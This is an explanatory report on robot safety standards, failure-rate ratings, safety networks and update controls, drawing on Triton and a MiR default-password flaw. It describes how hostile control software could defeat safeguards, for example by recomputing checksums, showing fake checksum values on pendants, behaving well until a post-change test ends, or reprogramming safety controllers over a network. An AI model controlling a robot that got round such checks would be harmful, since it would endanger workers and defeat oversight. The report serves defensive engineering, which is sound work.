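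### What the ratings count

Robot makers rate safety functions on two scales. ISO 13849-1 runs from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. IEC 62061, the version of IEC 61508 for machinery, runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 3. For safety functions that act often or continuously, each level on either scale is a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from acting when needed, so a fault that stops the robot for no reason doesn't count.

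| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | About 333,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10 million hours |

A robot that works 2,000 hours a year, with a safety function at the highest dangerous failure rate PL d allows, would have one dangerous failure every 500 years on average. No robot lasts that long, so the figure describes many robots over their normal working lives.

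The rating applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the motor power. If a laser scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 10⁻⁸ and the contactors 2 × 10⁻⁷, the protective stop has a total rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. This total meets PL d, even though the controller alone would meet the limit for PL e.

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machine builders don't use, and it limits how low a failure rate anyone may claim. A draft of the third edition, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest permissible target for a single safety system in continuous use at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The commission considers this the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

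### Random faults and design errors

These rates come from random hardware faults, such as worn contacts, cracked solder joints and memory bits flipped by stray radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a manufacturer that has tested or sold thousands of the same part can estimate its failure rate.

Design errors, which the standards call systematic faults, behave differently. Suppose a programmer enters a speed limit of 2,500 millimetres per second instead of 250. Every robot with that program has the error from its first day. Each time the arm moves at a speed between these two speeds, both processors calculate that it is below the limit and leave the motors on.

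IEC accepts that engineers can't, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, so it sets rules for the design work. These cover specifications, reviews, tests and independent assessment, and are stricter for higher levels. A company that meets them all may claim the target failure rate for its safety function. A SIL 2 rating therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement that the designers worked carefully enough.

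AI models fit this system poorly because nobody writes down the rules that a learned model follows. The 2025 draft sorts software into technology classes by how well existing safety methods suit it. The standard applies to class I, and to class II only with extra requirements from another document. It doesn't cover class III, though the hardware that runs class III software can still have a SIL. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise a humanoid with a "SIL 2 computer" while the AI model on that computer had no safety rating. Gofore considers it an open question how much testing such software needs.

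### When both channels fail together

Two channels are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A failure stays hidden for 100 hours, perhaps because it affects a contactor that nobody checks until the next time the gate opens. The robot loses its protection if the second channel also fails within those 100 hours, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 0.001. Either channel can fail first, so the rate for the pair is

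2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is in the range for PL e.

Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as an overheated control cabinet. These shared failures add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the rate from independent failures. The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the pair only reaches PL d. Finding hidden faults twice as fast would reduce the total by just 10⁻⁸ per hour.

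ISO 13849-1 addresses common cause failures with a scored checklist. Designers earn points for measures such as separating the cables of the two channels, using different technologies and protecting against excess voltage, and they need at least 65 points out of 100. According to IEC, the hardware part of the new IEC 61508 adds an annex of requirements on common cause failures.

Software is an especially strong common cause of failure, because both processors usually run programs compiled from the same source code. A harmful update changes both, so comparing them reveals no disagreement. A maker could have two teams write separate programs for two different processors, at considerable cost. This would help against one team's mistake or one dishonest programmer, but not against a hostile maker that signs both programs.

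Some designs also run the safety program on the same chip as ordinary programs, which must not overwrite the safety program's memory or take up its processor time. Gofore reports that the third edition updates the techniques for keeping the programs apart. Engineers developed many of these techniques to contain programming errors, but hostile control software could search for ways around them.

### Ten thousand robots and one update

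A company has 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, with a protective stop at the upper limit of PL d. The expected number of dangerous failures is

10⁻⁶ × 10,000 × 2,000 = 20 per year.

The rating allows at most 20 such failures a year across the 10,000 robots. They would be spread over the year, one every two or three weeks on average, in unrelated robots. Most would injure nobody, because a failed protective stop does harm only if someone steps in front of the robot before the fault is found. If each failure stays hidden for 100 working hours, the fleet has 2,000 robot-hours without protection in a year, so about one robot in the 10,000 is unprotected at any given time.

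A bad update that disables the protective stop affects all 10,000 robots at once. In one eight-hour shift, the fleet would run for 80,000 robot-hours without protection, 40 times the annual total from random faults. For bad updates to cause no more than 20 failures a year on average, the chance of one could be at most 20/10,000, or 0.2% a year, which is one bad update every 500 years. No robot maker has existed long enough to show such a record, and a clean record would be little evidence of what an intruder might do next year.

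The same figures are much more encouraging for case 1. Suppose hostile control software runs all 10,000 robots for one eight-hour shift, with their safety controllers intact, and constantly commands them to drive into people. The expected number of new dangerous failures is 80,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.08. One robot was already unprotected, so the protective stop would still work on about 9,999 of them.

This result holds only if the sensor signals reach the safety controller without passing through the hostile software and the safety program has no design error that the software can exploit. The second condition is harder to check for hostile software than for accidents, because hostile software can try thousands of unusual movements until the safety program handles one wrongly. A normal production program might never trigger that error.

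### What ISO 10218 asks of a robot arm

ISO 10218 sets the safety levels that industrial robots need. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and task programs. The 2011 edition required PL d with Category 3 for safety-related control functions. Category 3, a structural requirement in ISO 13849-1, means that no single fault may disable the safety function and that the controller must detect such a fault where reasonably practicable. Meeting it usually meant using two channels.

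The 2025 edition largely drops that general rule and gives each safety function its own default level. IBF Solutions lists several from Part 2.

| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per hour at that PL |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 | Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Enabling switch | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ |

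The two options for the emergency stop aren't equally strict, since SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A lower level for the emergency stop makes sense for accidents, because people rarely press the button and the automatic safeguards should already have acted. Against hostile software, however, the stop with the lower rating can be the more dependable one. An emergency stop wired through relays may be rated only PL c, but it would still work after a malicious update that disabled a programmable protective stop rated PL d.

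The rules on structure have also become more flexible. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at an Austrian maker of automation equipment, describes three options in the draft. A designer could keep PL d with Category 3, choose SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, or choose SIL 2 with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The third option sets the maximum rate at less than half the usual SIL 2 limit but doesn't require a second channel. Markus Winter, one of the specialists, asked whether single-channel safety systems would now appear in robotics. The interview took place a year before the standard was published, so the final figures may differ.

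A single channel with a very low failure rate can protect against random faults as well as two channels can. Two channels have a small advantage against tampering, because someone who alters only one will probably make the two disagree and so stop the robot. This advantage disappears if one update file rewrites both channels.

Sources disagree on whether these default levels are binding. ISO's contents pages label the annex that lists them, Annex C, "normative" in both parts, which makes it part of the requirements. In Part 2 its title is "Safety function performance requirements". An IBF Solutions article calls the annex informative, which in an ISO standard means that it gives advice. Its author sits on ISO's robotics committee, so his description should be taken seriously, but he may have confused Annex C with the annexes after it, which are informative and cover documenting safety functions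 and an example of choosing a level.

IBF Solutions explains that a designer may depart from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which also takes more paperwork. A company that claims to follow the standard therefore can't ignore the annex, but it can justify a different level. Part 1 puts very weak robots in a separate class with lower requirements.

Many robots are outside this standard. Part 2 excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes the driving of mobile platforms that carry a robot arm. Of the three example machines, only the fenced arm is clearly covered, so a warehouse robot or a humanoid in a shop needs other standards.

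### The new cybersecurity clauses

Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 have new clauses on cybersecurity, one for design and one for the instruction handbook. ISO sells the full text, but its free previews show that each design clause takes up less than a page. In Part 1, which is roughly 100 pages long, the design clause and the next clause, on robot classes, both start on page 18. In Part 2, which is over 220 pages long, the design clause and the following chapter both start on page 28.

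The foreword to Part 1 limits the new requirements on security to "the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". This would cover an intruder who changes a speed limit but probably not one who copies production data. The documents required to apply Part 2 include ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and the hardware part of IEC 61508, but no security standard. The design clause could still briefly set useful requirements, such as protecting safety settings from unauthorized changes, but it is too short to include a full method for judging whether that protection is good enough.

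Other clauses may help indirectly. Both parts have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions, and Part 2 has another on verifying those settings. Part 2 also requires the handbook to cover remote interventions, which matters for arms that the manufacturer can service over a network.

### Checksums on a safety network

A safety controller often receives its signals as messages on a network. Siemens advertises in *Process Safety Systems* that PROFIsafe lets safety messages and ordinary messages share one cable. This saves wiring, but the network equipment between the safety devices may have no safety rating. Engineers handle this with a method called the black channel, in which they assume the network could lose, delay, repeat or damage any message and have the safety devices at each end check for these errors.

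Each message carries a number so the receiver can detect missing or repeated messages. An address identifies messages meant for another device, and a time limit catches delays. A checksum calculated from the contents detects damage. If a check fails or the messages stop, the receiver switches to its safe state, which for a robot arm means stopping. Gofore reports that the third edition of IEC 61508 includes the black channel, which was previously covered in separate standards.

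A simplified example shows how a checksum detects a corrupted message. A message to robot 7, numbered 41, sets a speed limit of 250 mm/s. The sender adds the three numbers to get 298, divides by 97 and sends the remainder, 7, as the checksum. If interference on the cable changes 250 to 251, the receiver calculates a remainder of 8, which doesn't match the checksum, and rejects the message.

Someone who deliberately changes the limit to 2,500 can do the same calculation. The new total is 2,548 and the remainder is 26, so they put 26 in the message and the receiver accepts it. Real safety networks use a cyclic redundancy check, a longer division that detects many more kinds of damage. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. But someone who alters a message deliberately can still make it pass every time by recalculating the checksum,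 because the method is public and involves no secret.

To detect deliberate changes, the system can replace the checksum with a message authentication code, which the sender calculates from the contents and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can practically produce a valid code for an altered message. But the factory has to install a key in every scanner and controller, and new keys in replacement devices. The calculation also takes time, which slightly increases the stopping distance.

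In case 1, the choice between checksums alone and an authentication code matters if a laser scanner's messages pass through the robot's main computer on their way to the safety controller. If the messages had only checksums, hostile control software could report an empty floor while somebody was standing there. An authentication code would limit the software to blocking the messages, which would make the robot stop. The key must be stored in the scanner and the safety controller, where the main computer can't read it. A separate cable from the scanner to the safety controller solves the same problem without keys.

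### Why IEC 61508 leaves malice to other standards

The new edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), sets no requirements for malevolent action outside the analysis of hazards and risks, according to its scope. A designer must consider that someone might tamper with the safety controller, but has to look in other documents for ways to prevent it. The 2025 draft added that if a security assessment found a reasonably foreseeable risk, it was essential to take measures against it, but the published scope of the version that went to the final vote doesn't repeat that sentence.

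The vote on the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but the edition is still listed as in development, so the 2010 edition remains current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The association is an industry group that contributes to the British side of the work.

Peter Ladkin, a German safety specialist who helped write the new edition, objected to this approach early on. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told colleagues that the draft "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. He had already cut back his work on the standard over the issue in 2019. He blamed large companies that wanted to avoid responsibility and liability, and engineers who knew computer security only superficially. He also rejected a senior engineer's view that nobody could have done anything about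 Triton, malware that targeted industrial safety controllers. The 2026 scope supports his description of what the standard omits, but it can't confirm his explanation for the omission.

There is a reasonable case for keeping safety and security standards separate, because a relay's failure rate changes little in ten years, while attackers may find new methods every month. The second edition of IEC 61508 came out in 2010, and detailed security rules from that year would now be badly out of date. However, the separation lets a maker earn a SIL for its controller without meeting any security standard, and a customer who sees only the SIL may not realise this.

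IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It introduces the "security environment", an area in which all relevant countermeasures are in place and working. A safety rating depends on such an environment because the calculated failure rate applies only while the controller still runs the program that the assessors approved. In the report, an insider is an entity that has permission to use a system but uses it in a way nobody approved. This definition would fit a dishonest employee or an AI agent with a valid login. Ladkin called the document "awful" and said that some German experts were trying to fix it.

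IEC TS 63074 gives machine builders more specific guidance on attacks against machine safety controls. According to iTeh Standards, it covers deliberate malicious actions and applies seven groups of requirements from IEC 62443 to safety controls. These include checking who is logging in, limiting what each user may do, protecting programs and data from changes, and restricting traffic between parts of a network. The guide also covers remote access, portable devices and direct physical connections. It does not cover rewiring or swapped components, so it would apply to someone plugging a laptop into a safety controller but not to someone bridging the gate switch with wire.

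The references between these documents aren't always up to date. The March 2026 version of IEC 62061 refers readers to TR 63074 for security measures, according to its description in the IEC's web store. UNE, the Spanish standards body, lists that earlier report as withdrawn in February 2023, the month the IEC published TS 63074. A careful engineer will find the newer document, but the outdated reference could mislead a company dealing with security for the first time.

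IEC 62443 comes closest to rating resistance to deliberate attacks. Its four security levels are based on the kind of attacker a system should resist. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and specialist knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. None of these levels has a failure rate, because nobody knows how many capable attackers will try or when, so an engineer can't add a security level to a safety integrity level (SIL) to get the total risk.

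IEC 62443 also has requirements for how a maker develops its products, which could make case 2 less likely by keeping intruders out of the build system. But these requirements depend on the maker wanting to keep intruders out, and a dishonest maker could follow the documented procedures, pass an audit and still sign a malicious release for its safety controllers.

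## Changing a safety controller's program or settings

A safety rating covers only the approved program, yet most programmable safety controllers have to accept a new program or new settings at some point. The maker can't know what machine a customer will build around the controller, so somebody has to enter which input belongs to which gate, how fast the arm may move and where it may reach during commissioning, when an installer sets up and tests a new robot cell. These settings change again when the factory fits a longer gripper or moves a fence. A technician who replaces a broken controller has to load the old program into the new one, and sometimes the maker has to correct the firmware.

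All of this work requires write access to the controller's memory, which someone could also use to cause case 3, an altered safety controller. Manufacturers and factories guard against this with passwords, checksums, key switches, separate networks and tests after each change.

### A default password in MiR's robots

A password limits changes to people who know it. Software alone can defeat this protection, because a program can enter a stolen or guessed password.

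The safety controller in some of MiR's mobile robots still had its default password, which was easy to find in manuals, according to NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the official record of the flaw. An intruder could load an altered program that disabled the protective stop for objects too close to the robot, and could also change the laser scanners' settings. NIST warns that this would be hard to detect before an incident because the robot's navigation would keep working. The robot would still steer around people, so staff might not learn that the protective stop was disabled until the navigation made a mistake.

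MITRE's *RVD#2558* (2020) credits Bernhard Dieber of Joanneum Research with discovering the flaw and lists one affected model, the MiR100. The manufacturer's advisory, *PSA-007* (2021), covers all MiR robots shipped before June 2020, whatever their software version, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. An intruder would first need access to the robot's internal network, but a separate flaw could provide that through the robot's Wi-Fi.

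Since June 2020, MiR has given every robot's safety controller a unique password, supplied on a printed sheet, so someone who learns one robot's password can no longer use it on another. The company asked owners of older robots to change the password themselves. MiR last revised the advisory in September 2025. That version still contained the request but no figure for how many owners had changed their passwords.

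### Checksums and the screens that show them

Staff can use checksums to detect changes to the settings. MiR publishes five for the MiR250: one for the safety controller and two for each laser scanner. A technician connects a PC to the robot's network, reads the current values with SICK's configuration program and compares them with the published ones. Rockwell Automation's *Download/Upload a Safety Application Program* requires users who load a safety program to manually compare its safety signature with the one in the factory's safety records.

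A checksum doesn't prevent a change, and it reveals one only if somebody checks it. According to ABB's *Product manual*, an ordinary task program on the CRB 1100 arm can read the checksum of the safety settings. That makes automatic checks easy. But what the teach pendant displays also depends on the control software, so in case 1, hostile control software could show the approved checksum whatever the safety controller reported. Quarta and colleagues similarly made a pendant display "motors off" while the motors were on.

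Reading the checksum on a separate PC is more trustworthy, as long as nobody has tampered with the PC and the checksum doesn't pass through the robot's main computer. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility*, an add-on for its arms, lets external hardware monitor the checksum continuously, so nobody has to remember to check it. But if the add-on gets the checksum from the arm's operating software, hostile control software could falsify that too. If someone has replaced the firmware that calculates the checksum inside the safety controller, every screen may show the expected value.

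MiR's checksums are also only 32 bits long, too short to rule out a deliberate match.

ABB also has a procedure for approving new settings. A safety technician tests them, signs a report and marks them "validated" on the pendant, and then the person responsible for safety marks them "locked". The arm can still run in automatic mode with unlocked settings, though the pendant shows a warning. The procedure helps staff keep track of their work but does little to stop someone from deliberately using unapproved settings.

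### The key switch and the Triton case

Some safety controllers have a physical key switch and accept a new program only when the switch is in the "program" position, not the "run" position. In 2017 intruders used malware called Triton to attack Triconex safety controllers, which have this switch, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia that E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, shut down a plant when they detect dangerous conditions.

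*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the intruders had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. The plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice (Automation World, *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). At least six controllers also had their keys in the program position. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, the keys were left there because the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room.

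In June 2017, one controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August two emergency shutdown systems tripped, and this time investigators found the Triton malware. The plant stayed down for more than a week, but the malware had caused no physical damage.

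Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, as Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains. The shutdown began when a comparison between redundant processors failed, and the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The plant was partly lucky, because the comparison was designed to detect random faults, and better-written malware might have left all three processors in agreement. Andy Kling of Schneider Electric told Automation World that without the shutdown, the malware could have stayed in the system for years.

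If the keys had been in the run position, the intruders would probably have failed, at least until an engineer turned a key to the program position to make a legitimate change. Triton could install itself only while the key was in that position, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial security.

Turning the key back afterwards would not have stopped the malware. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (2018) quotes the government's analysis, which found that the installed malware could change the controller's memory "regardless of the key switch position". This suggests that the controller's firmware read the key's position and enforced it, so altered firmware could ignore the key.

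A key that physically disconnects the circuit for writing to permanent memory would be stronger. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the running program might still alter working memory, but the changes would last only until the next restart. No key can detect whether a program is malicious. In case 2, a technician following every instruction would turn the key to install a correctly signed malicious release, then turn it back.

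The same weakness appears when someone turns the key after the program has been altered. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which several US agencies updated in July, describes attacks on ordinary industrial controllers at water, energy and government sites. The intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic and falsified data on operators' screens. The agencies advise owners to check the program before putting the physical switch in the run position, because the switch locks in whatever program is already there.

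### Separate networks and tests after a change

If the safety controller shares a network with everything else, operators can see its data on their usual screens and the factory saves on wiring, but anyone who breaks into that network can also reach the controller. Dragos describes an alternative in which a firewall lets other computers read the safety data but blocks programming commands. With this setup, however, an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to change anything.

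For plants that need readings from their safety systems, the FBI recommends a gateway whose hardware carries data only outward. Software can't send anything inward through such a gateway, though it can get through a firewall that has a flaw or a wrong setting. Malware could still arrive on a technician's laptop or USB stick, so plants also need to control what people plug in.

A robot could use the same arrangement internally. Its main computer needs to know why the safety controller has stopped the motors, but it doesn't need to reprogram it. Under MiR's instructions, a technician reads the checksums by connecting to the safety controller through the robot's own network, so the separation is incomplete on the MiR250.

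Testing after a change is the final safeguard. ABB requires a full functional test after a device update on one of its safety controllers. The test must be done on the finished machine, with its real sensors, motors and software. Rockwell Automation requires testing after a new safety program is loaded, unless the program already has a safety signature.

A test will catch crude sabotage, such as an arm that keeps moving after the tester opens the gate or one that moves faster than the limit when the tester measures its speed. But software alone can defeat a test, as it can a staged release, by behaving properly until the test is over. An intruder who can change only the settings has fewer ways to hide, because a speed limit that is set too high stays too high during the test, where measuring the speed would reveal it.

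### How far the evidence carries over to robots

Triton is evidence from a refinery, and what it shows about staff behavior is the part that applies best to robots. Staff left six keys in the wrong position at a plant where a failure could release toxic gas. Factory staff have the same reasons to leave a controller open to changes, such as a long walk, a deadline or another change planned for the next day. Operators of a warehouse with a hundred robots shouldn't assume their staff will do better.

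Robots are also easier to attack in large numbers than refineries are. Every refinery has its own safety program, which is why Dragos judged that Triton would be hard to reuse elsewhere. Robots of one model often share a safety configuration, which is why MiR can publish a single list of checksums for the MiR250. An altered configuration that worked on one robot would probably work on others of the same model.

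Robots have an advantage in other respects. A refinery's safety system may go years without an emergency, so it could stop working without anyone noticing. A warehouse robot's protective stop acts far more often, so workers have more chances to see it fail, although good navigation can hide the failure. The red emergency stop button is used much less, so the operator would have to test it on a schedule. Taking a robot suspected of a fault out of service is also much cheaper than shutting down a refinery. Petro Rabigh restarted after the June fault without finding the cause, whereas a warehouse could set one robot aside for a month.

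The attackers' resources differ as well. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute, and few groups of that kind are likely to spend a year attacking a warehouse. Exploiting the default password in MiR's robots would have taken far less skill. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, by the German occupational safety commission KAN, says the revised standard generally treats security level 2 of IEC 62443 as adequate for parts that can change safety settings. That level is meant to stop simple attacks, so it should rule out a password printed in a manual, but it isn't meant to stop attackers like those behind Triton.

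Jeffries and colleagues also conclude that a plant needs some protection that no program can change, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays. On a robot, an emergency stop wired through relays gives that kind of protection.

### Remote updates or a person on site

In *Remote update of safety controller*, on Bosch Rexroth's online forum, Servodude argued for updating safety controllers remotely instead of travelling to each machine. Servodude could already update the ordinary software of machines around the world this way. According to the reply, new firmware still requires a visit, although newer versions of the controller accept it from a memory card. An engineer can send a new safety program over the network, but someone then has to check the machine's safety functions again.

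Other manufacturers allow more. Schneider Electric's *Remote Controlling of the SLC* describes a control page for one of the company's safety controllers, where a user can log in, change the password, load a new safety program and give confirmations that would otherwise require someone at the device. On a PLCnext controller, one command can write and start the ordinary program and the safety program together. Loupe's *SafeRemote Library* goes further by providing code that lets a machine's own control program set up or update its safety controller from a stored file. If hostile control software could use that code, and the password was stored beside it, case 1 would turn into case 3 without outside help.

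Rockwell Automation's controllers accept safety programs over a network, but a locked controller accepts only a program whose signature matches the one it already holds. The company's *Download Considerations for a Safety Project* lists checks of the firmware version, safety signature and lock status before a download begins. Someone must unlock the controller before loading a different program, and the download deletes the old signature. Staff can look for the loss of that signature as a sign of a change. However, the lock is a software function, and an intruder with the right permissions could unlock the controller remotely.

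The main argument for remote updates is speed. Suppose a company has 2,000 robots and the maker discovers a flaw that would let an intruder disable their protective stops. If each update takes a technician an hour, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 working days to update them all, not counting travel. A remote update could reach all 2,000 overnight.

Real repairs can take much longer than that. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the Triconex controller in June 2018, and almost four years later the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. By 2026, five years had passed since MiR asked for the old passwords to be changed.

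Speed is a disadvantage if the update is malicious. A remote update would remove the protection from all 2,000 robots in one night. Technicians would have updated at most 160 robots by the end of the second day, and the company could stop there if a test revealed the sabotage. If no test did, they would go on to update the rest. Requiring a person on site therefore slows down a dishonest maker but doesn't stop it. The requirement gives much stronger protection against an intruder who has no accomplice in the building.

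Requiring a person on site to change a safety controller seems better overall. An intruder can exploit most flaws only by reaching the controller, which is harder if it accepts no changes over the network, so a slow repair is less risky. Dragos also points out that safety programs should change much less often than ordinary control software, so technicians need to visit less often. The exception is an error that endangers people without an intruder, such as a wrong speed limit in the maker's firmware. A company could then take its robots out of service until a technician arrived, which is safe for most arms, but it may lose weeks of production.

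A compromise would be to send the file over the network but let the safety controller install it only after someone at the robot has pressed a button wired directly to the controller. That person would then test the safety functions. No one would have to carry laptops and key files around, and hostile software couldn't install a file without someone pressing the button.

Kollmorgen's *Validation* describes a motor drive with a similar button. The drive has built-in safety functions and stays in its safe state until someone has compared its displayed safety ID with the paperwork and pressed the button on the drive twice within ten seconds. But Kollmorgen doesn't require a user to validate safety parameters that arrive over the drive's safety network. A factory that chose the drive for its button would need to know whether its machine sends the parameters that way.

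## Fences, mechanical stops and limits on force

A fence has no software to alter, but a limit on an arm's force may be only a number in a safety controller. Gate switches and light curtains fall between the two because they need electricity but not always software. ISO 10218-1:2025 similarly has separate clauses on mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic limits on a robot's motion. Hostile software has fewer ways to defeat safeguards that need less software, but these safeguards usually restrict the robot's work more.

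### Fences

A fence needs no power, sensors or program, so it keeps people away from the arm equally well in all three cases. It is much less reliable at holding the arm in. *Robot safety*, a guide from the Swedish fence maker Axelent, warns customers against relying on "robot-safe" fences, even those that have passed impact tests of 2,000 joules or more. An arm that hits a strong fence at high speed will still bend it, and people can put their fingers through the mesh. Axelent wants a gap of 120 to 200 mm between the outside of the fence and the robot's farthest reach. ABB asks for a fence that can withstand the arm's force, which is a sensible backup, but something else has to stop the arm first.

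The right position for a fence depends on what limits the arm. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, distinguishes three spaces. The maximum space is everything the arm can reach with its tool and load. The restricted space is the part to which limiting devices confine the arm, including the distance the arm travels after a device acts. The operating space is the part the arm's program actually uses.

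Only the control software keeps an arm inside its operating space, so the fence has to enclose the restricted space or, if the arm has no limiting devices, the maximum space. In case 1, the arm could reach a fence just outside the operating space, even if that fence had seemed adequate for years.

Parts can also fly over a fence. OSHA lists broken tools and failed grippers among the causes of injuries from flying objects. A part that comes loose while moving straight up at 5 m/s rises another 1.3 m, so one released at head height could clear a 2-metre fence.

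A fence also doesn't protect the workpiece or the people who later use the product. Hostile control software could make slightly weak welds all day while the arm follows its usual path. Nobody outside the cage would notice, as with the small deviation that Quarta and colleagues produced.

Nearby structures may increase the danger to a person already inside the fence. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker entered a cell during automatic operation and the back of the robot's arm pinned them against a post, which the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA suggests that the cell's guarding was inadequate and the post was badly placed. DGUV calls for at least half a metre between the robot and the fence when technicians test an arm at full speed from inside.

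### Steel stops

A mechanical stop is a block or pin that a joint runs into at the end of its permitted range. Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops* describes adjustable stops for a robot's first two joints, strong enough to absorb the energy of the moving arm at its nominal load and speed. The customer has to order them separately from the robot.

The words "nominal load and speed" matter in case 1 because an arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. An arm moving 20% faster than its nominal speed hits the stop with 44% more energy. The motor may also keep pushing after the impact. A stop meant to hold against hostile software should therefore withstand the most the motor can do, which may exceed the maker's nominal figures.

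Fairground rides that carry passengers on a robot arm usually rely on mechanical stops to keep the arm clear of its surroundings. DGUV explained in 2015 that designers would need great effort to guarantee a repeatable stopping distance with control-based limits. A steel stop avoids most of that problem because the arm can't travel far past it.

Mechanical stops give only rough control over where an arm can go. Two stops on the base joint confine the arm to a wedge of floor, but don't keep it away from a workbench inside that wedge. A technician needs tools to move the stops, which is inconvenient in a factory that changes products every week but also makes the limits harder for an intruder to change.

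### Robots too weak to do much harm

Another physical safeguard is to build an arm that is light, slow and weak. ISO 10218-1:2025 recognises such arms as Class I robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the three conditions, all of which an arm must meet:

- its moving parts have a mass of 10 kg or less;
- its tool can move at no more than 250 mm/s;
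- it can exert a force of no more than 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who has chaired the ISO working group behind the standard, stressed that these figures refer to the arm's maximum capability without any limiting functions (Nelson Shea, 2022). An arm that can move at 1 m/s therefore doesn't qualify even if software limits it to 250 mm/s.

The standard's force test measures how hard the arm can clamp something, both downwards and sideways. Clamping is usually worse than a bump because the trapped person can't move away and the force continues. The 50 N limit comes from research at the University of Mainz on when people begin to feel pain. Ferraro and colleagues report that the limit is below the onset of pain for every part of the body studied.

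Pain also depends on the area of contact. A force of 50 N on 0.5 cm² produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which Ferraro and colleagues also place below the onset of pain. They asked for clarification of the standard's test method because it gives the minimum contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another, and the larger area would halve the pressure.

The classification covers the arm without a tool. The same 50 N applied through a screwdriver tip with an area of 1 mm² produces a pressure of 5,000 N/cm². Axelent gives the example of a robot holding a syringe of poison, where speed and force hardly matter.

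Class I robots need only PL b for their safety functions, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve. This is reasonable for the bare arm, which is still weak if a safety function fails, but not for an arm with a dangerous tool. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that depends on both the arm, at PL b, and the gripper, at PL c. If the failure rates are unknown, the installer can claim only PL b for the whole function and may have to add separate protection.

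A Class I arm should stay weak in all three cases if its motors and gears set the limits. If drive firmware limited a stronger motor instead, a hostile update could remove that limit. The rule against counting limiting functions should exclude such an arm from Class I, but a force test with the original firmware might not reveal the spare capacity. Buyers worried about case 2 could ask the maker what the motor would do at the highest current its drive can supply.

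IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements for safety functions but none of the Class I limits. Most arms on moving bases will also be in Class II, because the mass of the base counts towards the 10 kg limit.

### Limit switches and gate interlocks

An electromechanical limit switch sits near the end of a joint's range. A raised part on the joint presses the switch, which opens a circuit and can cut motor power through relays without any program. The arm then keeps moving until its brakes stop it, whereas a steel stop would physically block it. In the earlier stopping example, an arm moving at 2 m/s needed 0.5 m to stop on its brakes alone, so the restricted space would extend that far beyond the switch.

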